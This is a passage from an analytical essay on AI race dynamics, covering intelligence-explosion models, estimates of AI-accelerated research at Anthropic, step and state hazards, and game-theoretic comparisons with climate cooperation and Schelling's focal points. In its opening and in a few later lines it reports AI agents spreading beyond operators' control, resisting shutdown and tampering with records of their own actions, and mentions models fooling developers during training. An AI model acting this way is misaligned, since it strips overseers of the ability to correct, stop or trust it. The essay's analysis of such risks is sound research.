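One candidate for a sharp threshold is the point at which people lose the ability to switch an AI system off. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that might spread beyond their operators' computers and form networks that are hard to contain. Once that happens, nobody can shut the model down, so the change is abrupt even if the model's hacking skill improved gradually. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They point out that the agents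 that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

The danger could also have a sharp edge where one country gets far enough ahead of its rivals. *Against racing to AGI* discusses a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination, though it gives reasons to doubt that winning the race would bring one. Until some country has such a lead, rivals can check one another. This edge depends on the gap between countries, so a limit on the capability of any one model would not mark it.

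Both edges would arrive sooner, and with less warning, if AI began to speed up AI research.

### Research that speeds itself up

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do still more research, so that years of advances arrive within months. Whether the loop runs away depends on a contest between a growing research workforce and ideas that become harder to find. Chan and colleagues write it as

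dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, for example how little computation it needs to reach a given ability, and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves. In the long run, software quality doubles r = λ/β times for each doubling of research labour.

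Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, because the same chips can run twice as many copies. If the doubled workforce produces more than one further doubling of quality, r is above 1 and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and the acceleration fades.

The table uses this model with β set to 1. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements now take to double training efficiency. Nine doublings would make the software about 500 times as efficient.

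| Return to research (r) | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.8 months | 75 months |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 41 months |
| 1.2 | 2.6 months | 25 months |
| 1.4 | 1.5 months | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 0.4 months | 10 months |

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Their average corresponds roughly to the fourth row. In that case, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

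The estimates are shaky. Their 90 percent intervals start at 0.38, 0.73 and 1.07, so two of the three include values at which no explosion would happen. Computing power grew quickly during the years that Ho and Whitfill studied, and some of the progress they credit to research may have come from more chips, which would make the estimate of r too high. But most such estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low. The equation also cannot hold forever. With the averaged figures, it implies infinitely many doublings within about 19 months, which is physically impossible, so r must eventually fall below 1.

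This condition is a sharp edge, since values of r just above and just below 1 eventually lead to opposite results. But a developer would find it hard to tell whether r was above or below 1 for most of the first year, because the first two doublings take 9.3 months when r is 0.9 and 8.7 months when r is 1.1.

Other obstacles could stop the loop even if r is high. If experiments need proportionally more chips as frontier models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot cause an explosion. Some research tasks may be hard to automate. Training runs can last three months or more, twice as long as the fifth doubling in the fourth row, so developers would have to find ways to improve a model without training a new one from scratch.

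### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

The equation above describes what happens after AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress could already sustain its own acceleration while people still do part of the work, with no growth in staff or computing power. They find that it could if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

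- the return to research, which they put at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, which is almost unknown
- how much capability rises when software becomes more efficient, which they put at 6.5

Capability is measured here with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale. The unknown quantity then has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research more than about 15 percent more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

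Anthropic's engineers reported being about four times as productive with its best model in early 2026. AI had advanced 16 index points since the company's coding assistant first appeared, so the gain was about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and they conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. Their conclusion depends on the return to research. If the return were 1.7 rather than 1, which is within the range Chan and colleagues report, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. The two papers count research inputs differently, so this comparison is a reason to distrust a firm answer in either direction.

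They also expect acceleration to come in "growth spurts". Suppose AI can improve a process that accounts for half the cost of training a model, but can't improve the rest. Even if AI made that process free, training would still cost half as much as before, and progress would then slow again. Spurts are most likely where it is easy to check whether an idea worked, such as in making code run faster. AI could therefore accelerate at mathematics and programming while improving at its ordinary pace in messier work, in which case some dangerous abilities would arrive long before others.

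Newer evidence comes from Anthropic, which has set itself a threshold at which AI's help doubles the pace of progress. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross it, and its August risk report reached the same conclusion about its models. METR was given about eleven weeks of access to internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

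METR published its main estimate the same day, 5 November. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI and says the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

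Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warned that the speed-up may apply only to "well-specified tasks" that software can grade, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between easily checked and messy work would suggest the same limit. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

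Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the company did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold by itself.

If AI's help doubled the speed of research once and then stopped growing, progress would be faster for a while and then slow again as ideas got harder to find. A sharp edge depends on whether each new model adds enough to the next for the speedup to sustain itself. Anthropic staff who used its best unreleased model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15 percent a point, productivity doubles in about five index points, so if the newer model is less than five points ahead,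 the staff's figures would put Anthropic over Cunningham and colleagues' line. Self-reports from people who like their tools are weak evidence for that, and a productive engineer may still have to wait for chips. But the reports do suggest that a calculation made in September could be out of date by November.

### What a jump in test scores means

People often look for a sharp edge in test results, where sudden leaps are common, but many of these leaps come from the way the tests are scored. If a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right, a model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time completes the task 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step, the success rate is 11 percent, at 90 percent it is 35 percent, and at 99 percent it is 90 percent. The underlying skill improves steadily, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

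Jason Wei and colleagues reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that many abilities were absent in small models and appeared unpredictably in large ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that more than 92 percent of the cases on one large set of tests involved two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. When they scored arithmetic by how close an answer came to the right one, the improvement looked smooth.

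This is good evidence that ability grows smoothly, but weaker evidence that danger does. A cyberattack with ten steps does no damage until all ten work, so the all-or-nothing score may be the better measure of danger.

The record since then still looks smooth when averaged over many tests. Cunningham and colleagues describe the capabilities index as rising almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, by about 15 points for each tenfold increase. METR found a bend in the trend over time, which the public could easily have mistaken for a jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone looking only at released models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That reading doesn't hold once the models Anthropic kept to itself are included.

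### Harm that builds up

Some researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe without crossing a sharp capability threshold. Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this "accumulative" risk, as opposed to the "decisive" kind in which a powerful AI system takes over. *Against racing to AGI* summarises the process she describes as a series of disruptions that each leave societies less stable and less able to respond, until they collapse and cannot recover.

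*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a more gradual danger. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and cooperate. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to care what people want, even if no AI system disobeys anyone. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it, since a company that refuses to automate loses to one that does.

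Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, that these will make one another worse, and that the combined result could destroy humanity's long-term potential. The harms he lists include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, accidents and falling wages. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of harms (four harms can combine in six pairs, and eight in 28), so damage could rise steeply even if each harm grew slowly.

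Bales deliberately assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds AI agents with limitless goals. He claims only that a catastrophe under these conditions is plausible enough to study. His argument is a reason to think that avoiding a sharp edge would not be enough for safety, but it is not evidence that no sharp edge exists. *Against racing to AGI* makes the related point that different routes to disaster rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest.

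Gradual harm in one way makes it harder for rivals to hold back than a sharp threshold does. It depends on how widely people use AI as well as on how capable the best model is, so a halt at the frontier would not stop it, and no developer has reason to think its own next model will be the one that does the damage. Their position is close to that of the ten people with tokens, where each is always better off giving nothing. On the other hand, people can see harm that builds up slowly while there is still time to respond. But in Kasirzadeh's scenario, gradual harm ends in a sudden collapse, which is a reason not to rely on having that time.

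### The same odds with different lessons

Before developers start raising capability, a sharp threshold at an unknown point can be impossible to distinguish from a danger that rises steadily. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200 on some scale of capability, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range. A developer that sets out from 100 to reach 150 then has a 50 percent chance of disaster on the way. The first step beyond 100 carries a risk of 1 in 100. If the developer reaches 150 safely, the threshold must be among the remaining 50 steps, so the next step carries a risk of 1 in 50. At 190, the risk of the next step is 1 in 10.

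Now suppose that there is no edge, and every step is a fresh gamble that gets a little worse. The first step has a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the second 1 in 99, and so on up to 1 in 51 for the fiftieth. The chance of surviving all fifty is

99/100 × 98/99 × 97/98 × … × 50/51 = 50/100

This is again 50 percent, and the two cases also match at every other level of capability along the way, so nobody could tell them apart by watching a single developer become more capable.

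If the danger begins at a hidden threshold that is the same for everyone, a developer that safely reaches a capability of 150 has shown that 150 is safe, and a rival can follow without adding any risk. If each step carries its own risk, the rival takes that risk again. Suppose one developer's climb to 150 has a 50 percent chance of causing disaster. If two developers make the climb, the total chance is still 50 percent in the first case but 75 percent in the second. With a hidden threshold, only the leader needs watching. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* describes this case, since its danger depends on how far the leader has gone. If each step carries its own risk, every developer at the frontier adds to the danger, and a limit that binds only the leader leaves much of the risk in place.

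A long run without disaster also reassures people more than it should. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that no edge exists, and otherwise it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200 on a capability scale. The first one-unit step above 100 then has a 1 in 200 chance of disaster. If capability reaches 150 safely, the chance that an edge lies ahead falls from a half to a third, but the risk of the next step rises to 1 in 150 because the edge, if it exists, must lie in a narrower range. This assumes that the range ends at 200. If the edge could lie at any level, with lower levels more likely, a long run without disaster could mean that the next step is safer.

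### The danger of standing still

Under a hidden edge, a developer that stops is safe. Real models may not be like that, because each month in which a dangerous model exists gives it, or someone who steals it, another chance to do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished these two sources of danger in 2014. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, defines them for AI:

- **Step hazard** is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability rises and not on how fast.
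- **State hazard** is the danger that comes from keeping a model that has already been built. It depends on how capable the model is, and it adds up month by month.

Slowing AI development spreads the same capability steps over more months. The risk from taking those steps (step hazard) stays the same, but the risk from time spent at a given capability level (state hazard) increases. During a pause, only state hazard accumulates.

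Hazards can be added, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). In an invented example, a developer plans a series of improvements with a total step hazard of 0.5, and the state hazard is 0.01 a month.

| Path | Months | Total step hazard | Total state hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 49% |
| Half speed, no extra safety work | 36 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 58% |
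| Half speed, with safety work that halves both hazards | 36 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 35% |

Slowing down makes things worse here if developers do nothing with the time. It helps only if the extra safety work cuts both hazards by more than about a fifth. This is a serious problem for an agreement that only requires developers to stop, because rivals who halted at a dangerous level would remain exposed to the state hazard for as long as the agreement held.

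How much of the danger is step hazard and how much is state hazard remains a matter of judgement. The danger that a model fools its developers during training is mostly step hazard. Theft, misuse and accidents with a model already in use are mostly state hazard, as is much of the gradual harm that Bales describes.

### A danger point that moves

Safety research can also shift the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) compares the capability frontier with the "safety range", the capabilities that people can handle safely. Danger arises when the frontier moves outside this range. People can respond by widening the range through safety work, getting better at judging how close the frontier is to the edge of the range, or holding the frontier back. Fudenberg and Koh's moving safety threshold is a mathematical version of much the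 same idea.

On this view, the capability at which AI becomes dangerous varies, just as the speed at which a car becomes dangerous depends on its brakes and the road. One developer may be able to safely handle a model that a careless rival cannot. Rivals therefore have less reason to share a fear of one particular level of capability. But they would gain from giving each other their safety research, since a disaster at either would harm both.

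Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that lowers the hazard of every later model. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that starts a year late can repeat the original path with an eighth of its chips instead of the half it would originally have needed, and can put the chips it saves into safety. In his main scenario, a developer that learns first and then catches up cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. That result is based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not on measurements. It also depends on how well lessons from today's models protect against stronger ones. If the knowledge becomes outdated, the safety range shrinks back while everyone waits.

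The safety range may also not widen evenly. Chan and colleagues expect that in hacking, AI could speed up defence about as much as attack. In biology it could help design both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out dose by dose. If AI research began to accelerate itself, the frontier would advance as fast as computers allowed, but parts of the safety range would still widen only as fast as factories and clinics could work.

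## How the AI race differs from the climate game

Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line is the loss from a catastrophe divided by what one player gains by contributing one unit less, which was 15.8 chips in their experiment. The AI race has a different gain, loss and range of possible thresholds, and one player's choice affects the others in a different way.

### How efforts add up

In the climate game, only the total cut in emissions matters, so one country's extra cuts make up for another's shortfall. Economists call this a summation game. In a weakest-link game, the smallest contribution determines the result for everyone, as the lowest stretch of a sea wall determines whether a town floods. If the danger of AI depends on the most advanced model, restraint is a weakest-link game, because nine developers who hold back cannot make up for a tenth who goes too far.

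Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride least in weakest-link games, where nobody can make up for another player's low contribution, and most in best-shot games, where only the largest contribution counts. Their experiments strongly confirmed both predictions. But their players moved one after another, which makes it easier to rely on others than in a race where rivals move at the same time and can't see each other's moves.

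Suppose that ten developers in a weakest-link game each gain €0.95 from a step forward and each lose €15 in a catastrophe. All ten start at the same point, and the threshold could lie anywhere in a range 20 steps wide. A step by one developer raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/20, an expected cost to it of €0.75, so it goes ahead. The dividing line is still a range 15.8 steps wide, as in the climate game. There, however, a player who saves €0.95 in this way costs the group an expected €7.50. Here, the other nine can follow the first developer without adding any risk, which leaves each of the ten €0.20 better off on average. When the range is wider than the dividing line, rivals would race because they all gain, and only people outside the race would have reason to object.

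If the range were 10 steps wide, taking a step would cost a developer €1.50, and nobody would want to take the first one. But cooperation would be fragile, because if each of ten developers independently held back with a probability of 90 percent, all ten would hold back only 35 percent of the time.

These advantages disappear if each developer's improvements carry their own risk, or if harm builds up as more people use AI, because the risks then add up much as emissions do.

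Some of the work that makes AI safer is closer to a best-shot game, because one developer's published discovery can protect everyone. Similarly, the first developer to reach a level of capability takes the risk, and the others learn from the result whether that level is safe. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that companies may delay deployment to free-ride on their rivals' experiments, but that an advantage from being first can make them deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar.

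### The prize for going ahead

In the AI race, a developer that speeds up may take customers and investors from those that slow down. A country that keeps polluting saves money, and some industry may move there, but it doesn't win a prize from the countries that cut their emissions.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates the engineering behind machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

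Slowing down gives safety research more time, which lowers the total hazard. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the hazard falls by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, the result is about 8.3 percent. Under a shared rule that maximised their joint payoff, the labs would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent. Of the 8-point difference, 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and 7.5 come from the prize.

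| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs race, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

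The climate game resembles the second row, where players ignore harm to others but gain nothing by beating them. In Gan's model, the prize raises what a lab gains by arriving a month earlier from 0.25 percent to 2.75 percent, a factor of 11. If a prize raised the gain from defecting by the same factor in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, the dividing line would fall from 15.8 chips to about 1.4.

The prize also removes much of the advantage of a weakest-link game. When every lab speeds up, none improves its odds of winning, so all take on more risk for little benefit.

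Gan's figures depend heavily on assumptions. He chose κ, which sets the size of the prize effect, to make the labs race at the speed in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not by measuring how much real companies want to win. The result also depends on which cause he removes first. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but if each lab already counts all the hazard that its own research adds, removing the prize closes only another 39 percent. These figures fall to 69 and 20 percent when he assumes that racing carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75.

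If one lab alone adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Safety rules that don't limit speed also help less than they seem to. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, if every lab raised its spending on safety from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, they would race faster and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent.

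The labs in Gan's model would get the same protection if they published every capability advance immediately, because no lab could then get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

A government that believes there is a prize for winning the AI race will race for it, even if the prize isn't real. Some writers doubt that it is. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the race with China is not worth running.

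### Who bears the loss

In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, each of the ten players lost €15 in a catastrophe, and nobody outside the group lost anything. Climate damage is less even, because some countries that pollute little suffer a lot. An AI catastrophe might hit the developer that caused it as hard as anyone else, which should make developers more careful.

This effect weakens when a developer expects someone else to cause the catastrophe anyway. In Tan's model, first posted as *The Suicide Region* (2025), the loss cancels out for that reason. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When the market is above a critical size, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the paper's three economists, told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms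 outside the race would suffer from a catastrophe too, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is considering an improvement that is worth $15 billion to it but carries a 1 percent chance of global catastrophe. Its expected loss is $10 billion, so it goes ahead, even if the world would lose a thousand times as much as the company in a catastrophe. The dividing-line formula includes only the losses the player cares about, so the line is narrower for a company than for a government that cares about its whole population.

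*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Individual leaders may also want superintelligence for themselves. In a discussion below *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, one reader pointed out that it could let them live almost forever instead of dying of old age. The post's author replied that company heads might think this way, but government leaders probably did not.

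### When the least cautious estimate decides

Everyone in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments knew the same range and the same odds. Governments negotiating over climate can draw on shared assessments from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. For AI, no organization has produced a range for the danger threshold that the main rivals accept. The risk estimates that Gan collects vary widely. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff at 75 percent. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25 percent. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates answer different questions, and there is no agreed way to reconcile them.

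When emissions add up, one country's optimism can cancel out another's pessimism. When any one developer can cross the threshold alone, the least cautious estimate decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this causes trouble even if everyone wants what is best for the world. If each of N people would wrongly judge a harmful project to be good with probability p, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

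1 − (1 − p)^N

In one example, a project's true value is −1, and each person's estimate of it has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16 percent chance of thinking the project is worthwhile.

| Number of developers who could go ahead | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

A developer can reduce the problem by asking what it would mean to be the only one in favor. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the true value is as uncertain as the estimates, each of four people should act only when their estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. In the example, this cuts the chance of a mistake from 50 percent to 9 percent, and the four would still go ahead with a project truly worth +1 about 94 percent of the time. Voting also helps, because a majority of five people would make the mistake only 3 percent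 of the time, compared with 58 percent if each could act alone.

A good agreement can fail for the same reason. If a worthwhile treaty needs four governments to ratify it, and each independently has a 16 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, at least one will reject it about half the time. Limits on AI could therefore fail because one government was too optimistic about AI or too pessimistic about the treaty.

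Real developers read much of the same research, so their errors are correlated and the curse is weaker than these figures suggest. But self-interest strengthens the curse, because a developer that wants the prize has a reason to believe its model is safe.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have often done a lot of good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made colleagues wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule of conformity might not have improved history. But the objection is weaker for actions that nobody can undo, and Petrov's decision was to hold back. The essay accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but says that people already understand the dangers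 there, which is not yet true of frontier AI.

When developers disagree about the threshold, whether they all stop depends on the most optimistic one. Suppose nine developers think the threshold lies within a range 10 steps wide, and a tenth thinks the range is 30 steps wide. If the dividing line is 15.8 steps, the nine would stop and the tenth would carry on.

### Fewer players

Nearly 200 countries take part in climate talks. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Mutual restraint is easier with fewer players. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back, two developers will both hold back 81 percent of the time, while ten will all do so only 35 percent of the time. The unilateralist's curse is also weaker in smaller groups. In Gan's model,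 two labs race much more slowly than three.

The number of players doesn't appear in Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, so having fewer players doesn't move the dividing line. But failure then does less harm to the group as a whole. With ten players, avoiding the catastrophe for certain is worth the cost to the group for any range up to 300 chips, so the players face a dilemma when the range is between 15.8 and 300. With two players and the same payoffs, they face a dilemma only when the range is between 15.8 and about 33 chips.

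A small group may also respond differently to limits on computing power. According to the same UChicago Harris account, giving firms more resources when few are competing may make AI safer, because they can spend more on safety as well as speed. A cap on resources could then do harm, but only if firms would have spent part of the extra money on safety.

The AI race has more than two players if smaller companies can catch up. Reaching a given level of ability takes less computation every year, and anyone can adapt an open model, so the number of players who could cross a fixed danger threshold will probably grow.

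### Speed and secrecy

Climate policy takes decades, which gives countries many chances to respond to one another. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many steps between developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones, but have a probability p of losing everything. Each step brings a small benefit, and finishing first brings a large one.

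In a short race, the final prize matters most. If everyone is unsafe, they get it s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so the group does better when everyone is safe if

p > 1 − 1/s

But safe behavior may still not spread. Against a safe rival, a safe developer gets half the prize and an unsafe one gets all of it. Against an unsafe rival, a safe developer gets nothing and an unsafe one gets half. If both kinds of rival are equally common, being unsafe wins three times as much on average, before counting its speed and risk. Safe behavior therefore spreads only if

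p > 1 − 1/(3s)

When unsafe developers are 50 percent faster, the two limits are 33 and 78 percent. Between these limits, developers would be better off if all were safe, but they end up unsafe. In a long race, the payments along the way matter more, and safe developers do better, as do those who start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Han and colleagues report similar results when developers share the losses from a disaster. The percentages mean little for real companies, which don't simply copy whoever is ahead, but the model gives a reason why a short race is harder to restrain. A short race also gives scientists less time to narrow the range of possible thresholds to within the dividing line.

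Secrecy makes it harder for AI developers to cooperate by copying one another's restraint. Countries can estimate one another's emissions from the fuel they burn, but a developer can keep its best model secret. Fudenberg and Koh found that companies that learn about each other's progress too late may be unable to sustain a slower pace that both would prefer.

However, knowing where a rival stands can also encourage risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent did and when they were behind, and they were more cautious when ahead. These results come from exploratory analyses and need confirmation, but they suggest that a developer may copy a rival's restraint if it sees it, and may take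 more risks if it sees only that it is behind.

### Whether cooperation gets easier with time

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that most problems of global cooperation get easier with time but that AGI does not. On this view, overfishing and climate change start as prisoners' dilemmas but turn into coordination games as damage becomes visible, the gains from cheating shrink, and repeated dealings let countries punish cheaters. The essay argues that none of these changes happens with AGI, because using a model doesn't deplete it, the first to build AGI may win permanently, and outsiders can't see a rival's progress or failures.

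The essay is too optimistic about climate. It produces the change by giving mutual cooperation a higher payoff in the long run, but doesn't show that real countries' payoffs change this way. Visible damage can make countries expect a larger loss, which moves the dividing line outwards, but everyone still shares the benefit of each country's cuts. In Barrett's twenty-country example, the loss they feared would have to grow about twentyfold to offset even a small uncertainty about the threshold. Time alone doesn't make climate cooperation easier, but it does get easier if scientists narrow the range of possible thresholds fast enough.

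The essay is also too pessimistic in calling the AI race a permanent prisoners' dilemma. Developers release new models every few months, so they have many chances to respond to one another before anyone could win permanently. AI failures can also be visible, as the Hugging Face attack showed a year after the essay appeared. The essay accepts that the race would become a coordination game if rivals came to believe they would probably lose control of their AI.

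The essay's better point is that this change won't happen by itself. A depleted fishery yields less to everyone who fishes there, whatever they believe, but a developer has to be persuaded that its AI is dangerous. The essay also explains why nuclear deterrence is an imperfect model for AI. A country that survives a first strike can retaliate, but a country may be unable to counter a rival's superintelligence. Nuclear tests also leave physical traces that other countries can detect.

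### Which climate findings carry over

The 15.8-chip dividing line is specific to one set of payoffs, but the reasoning behind it applies to others. A developer that can gain a lot for itself by adding a little to the risk will do so unless something else stops it, and a prize for being first makes that gain larger. An uncertain threshold therefore probably undermines cooperation on AI too, whenever getting ahead of rivals is valuable. Uncertainty about the size of the loss should still matter less, provided that rivals roughly agree on the average loss.

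The findings about pledges probably apply to the AI race as well. Students facing a wide range of possible thresholds promised about as much as the others but gave half as much, and a developer that could win a market by breaking its promise would have an even stronger reason to do the same. Early behavior seems to be a better guide than pledges, since what players did in the first round predicted what they did later in both Dannenberg and colleagues' climate experiment and the AI race experiment. All of these experiments used small stakes and the climate ones used students, so they are better evidence about which incentives matter than about how presidents or chief executives would behave.

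Of the climate game's features, free-riding on others' restraint applies least to the AI race. If the danger depends on the most advanced model, a leading developer cannot rely on others to hold back in its place.

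## Whether an agreed line can stand in for an unknown threshold

Supporters of red lines hope that rivals can agree where to stop even though nobody knows where the danger begins. Agreeing on a line doesn't change how the risk rises, so a step past it adds no more risk than the same step would without an agreement. The line can only change what rivals believe, what they expect of one another and how they respond to a breach. In some games, but not all, those changes are enough to keep rivals from crossing it.

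### Limits that enemies found without a treaty

The theory of such lines comes from the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* first appeared in 1960. He gave people puzzles in which they had to match a stranger's answer without talking. When he asked where and when they would meet someone in New York if no place or time had been set, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person chose the answer that the other was most likely to expect.

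This also works when interests conflict. In another puzzle, two commanders had to divide a map without talking. Each wanted as much land as possible, but they would fight if their lines overlapped or left a gap. Of 45 people, 28 drew the border exactly along the river. In a third puzzle, players had to pick the same letter as a partner who had already proposed one. Eight of nine accepted the proposal, although it paid them only $2 and another letter would have paid $5. Schelling called his samples unscientific, but the puzzles suggest that people will accept a line they dislike if they can't think of another that both sides would recognize.

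Schelling used the same idea to explain limits in war. His example was poison gas, which the main powers in the Second World War did not use against each other in battle, largely by tacit agreement. A rule allowing "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, while "no gas" was simple enough for each side to expect the other to think of it. Limits that differ only by degree are harder to hold. A negotiator who retreats from 60 percent to 50 can hold that position, but one who retreats to 49 seems likely to keep retreating.

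Schelling's most striking case is nuclear weapons. When he wrote, some were small enough for ground troops to use much like artillery, and some people argued that they were just another weapon. Schelling answered that the limit depended on a tradition of not using them, which each side knew the other recognized, rather than on what the weapons did. He expected only a limit of no use at all to hold, because no warhead size or kind of target was obvious enough for enemies to settle on. He also warned that breaking the tradition once might end it, because neither side could then count on it in the next war.

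A line for AI would therefore have to stand out from the alternatives. On one of Schelling's maps, with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who went to crossroads all chose different ones. AI companies' separate definitions of a critical risk are more like the crossroads. A ban on AI that copies itself without permission is closer to Schelling's "no gas". But a clear line may not follow the danger closely. Participants in the 2026 interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* were divided over red lines, and one complained that a more concrete line is more "decoupled" from the risk.

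### Why expectations are not always enough

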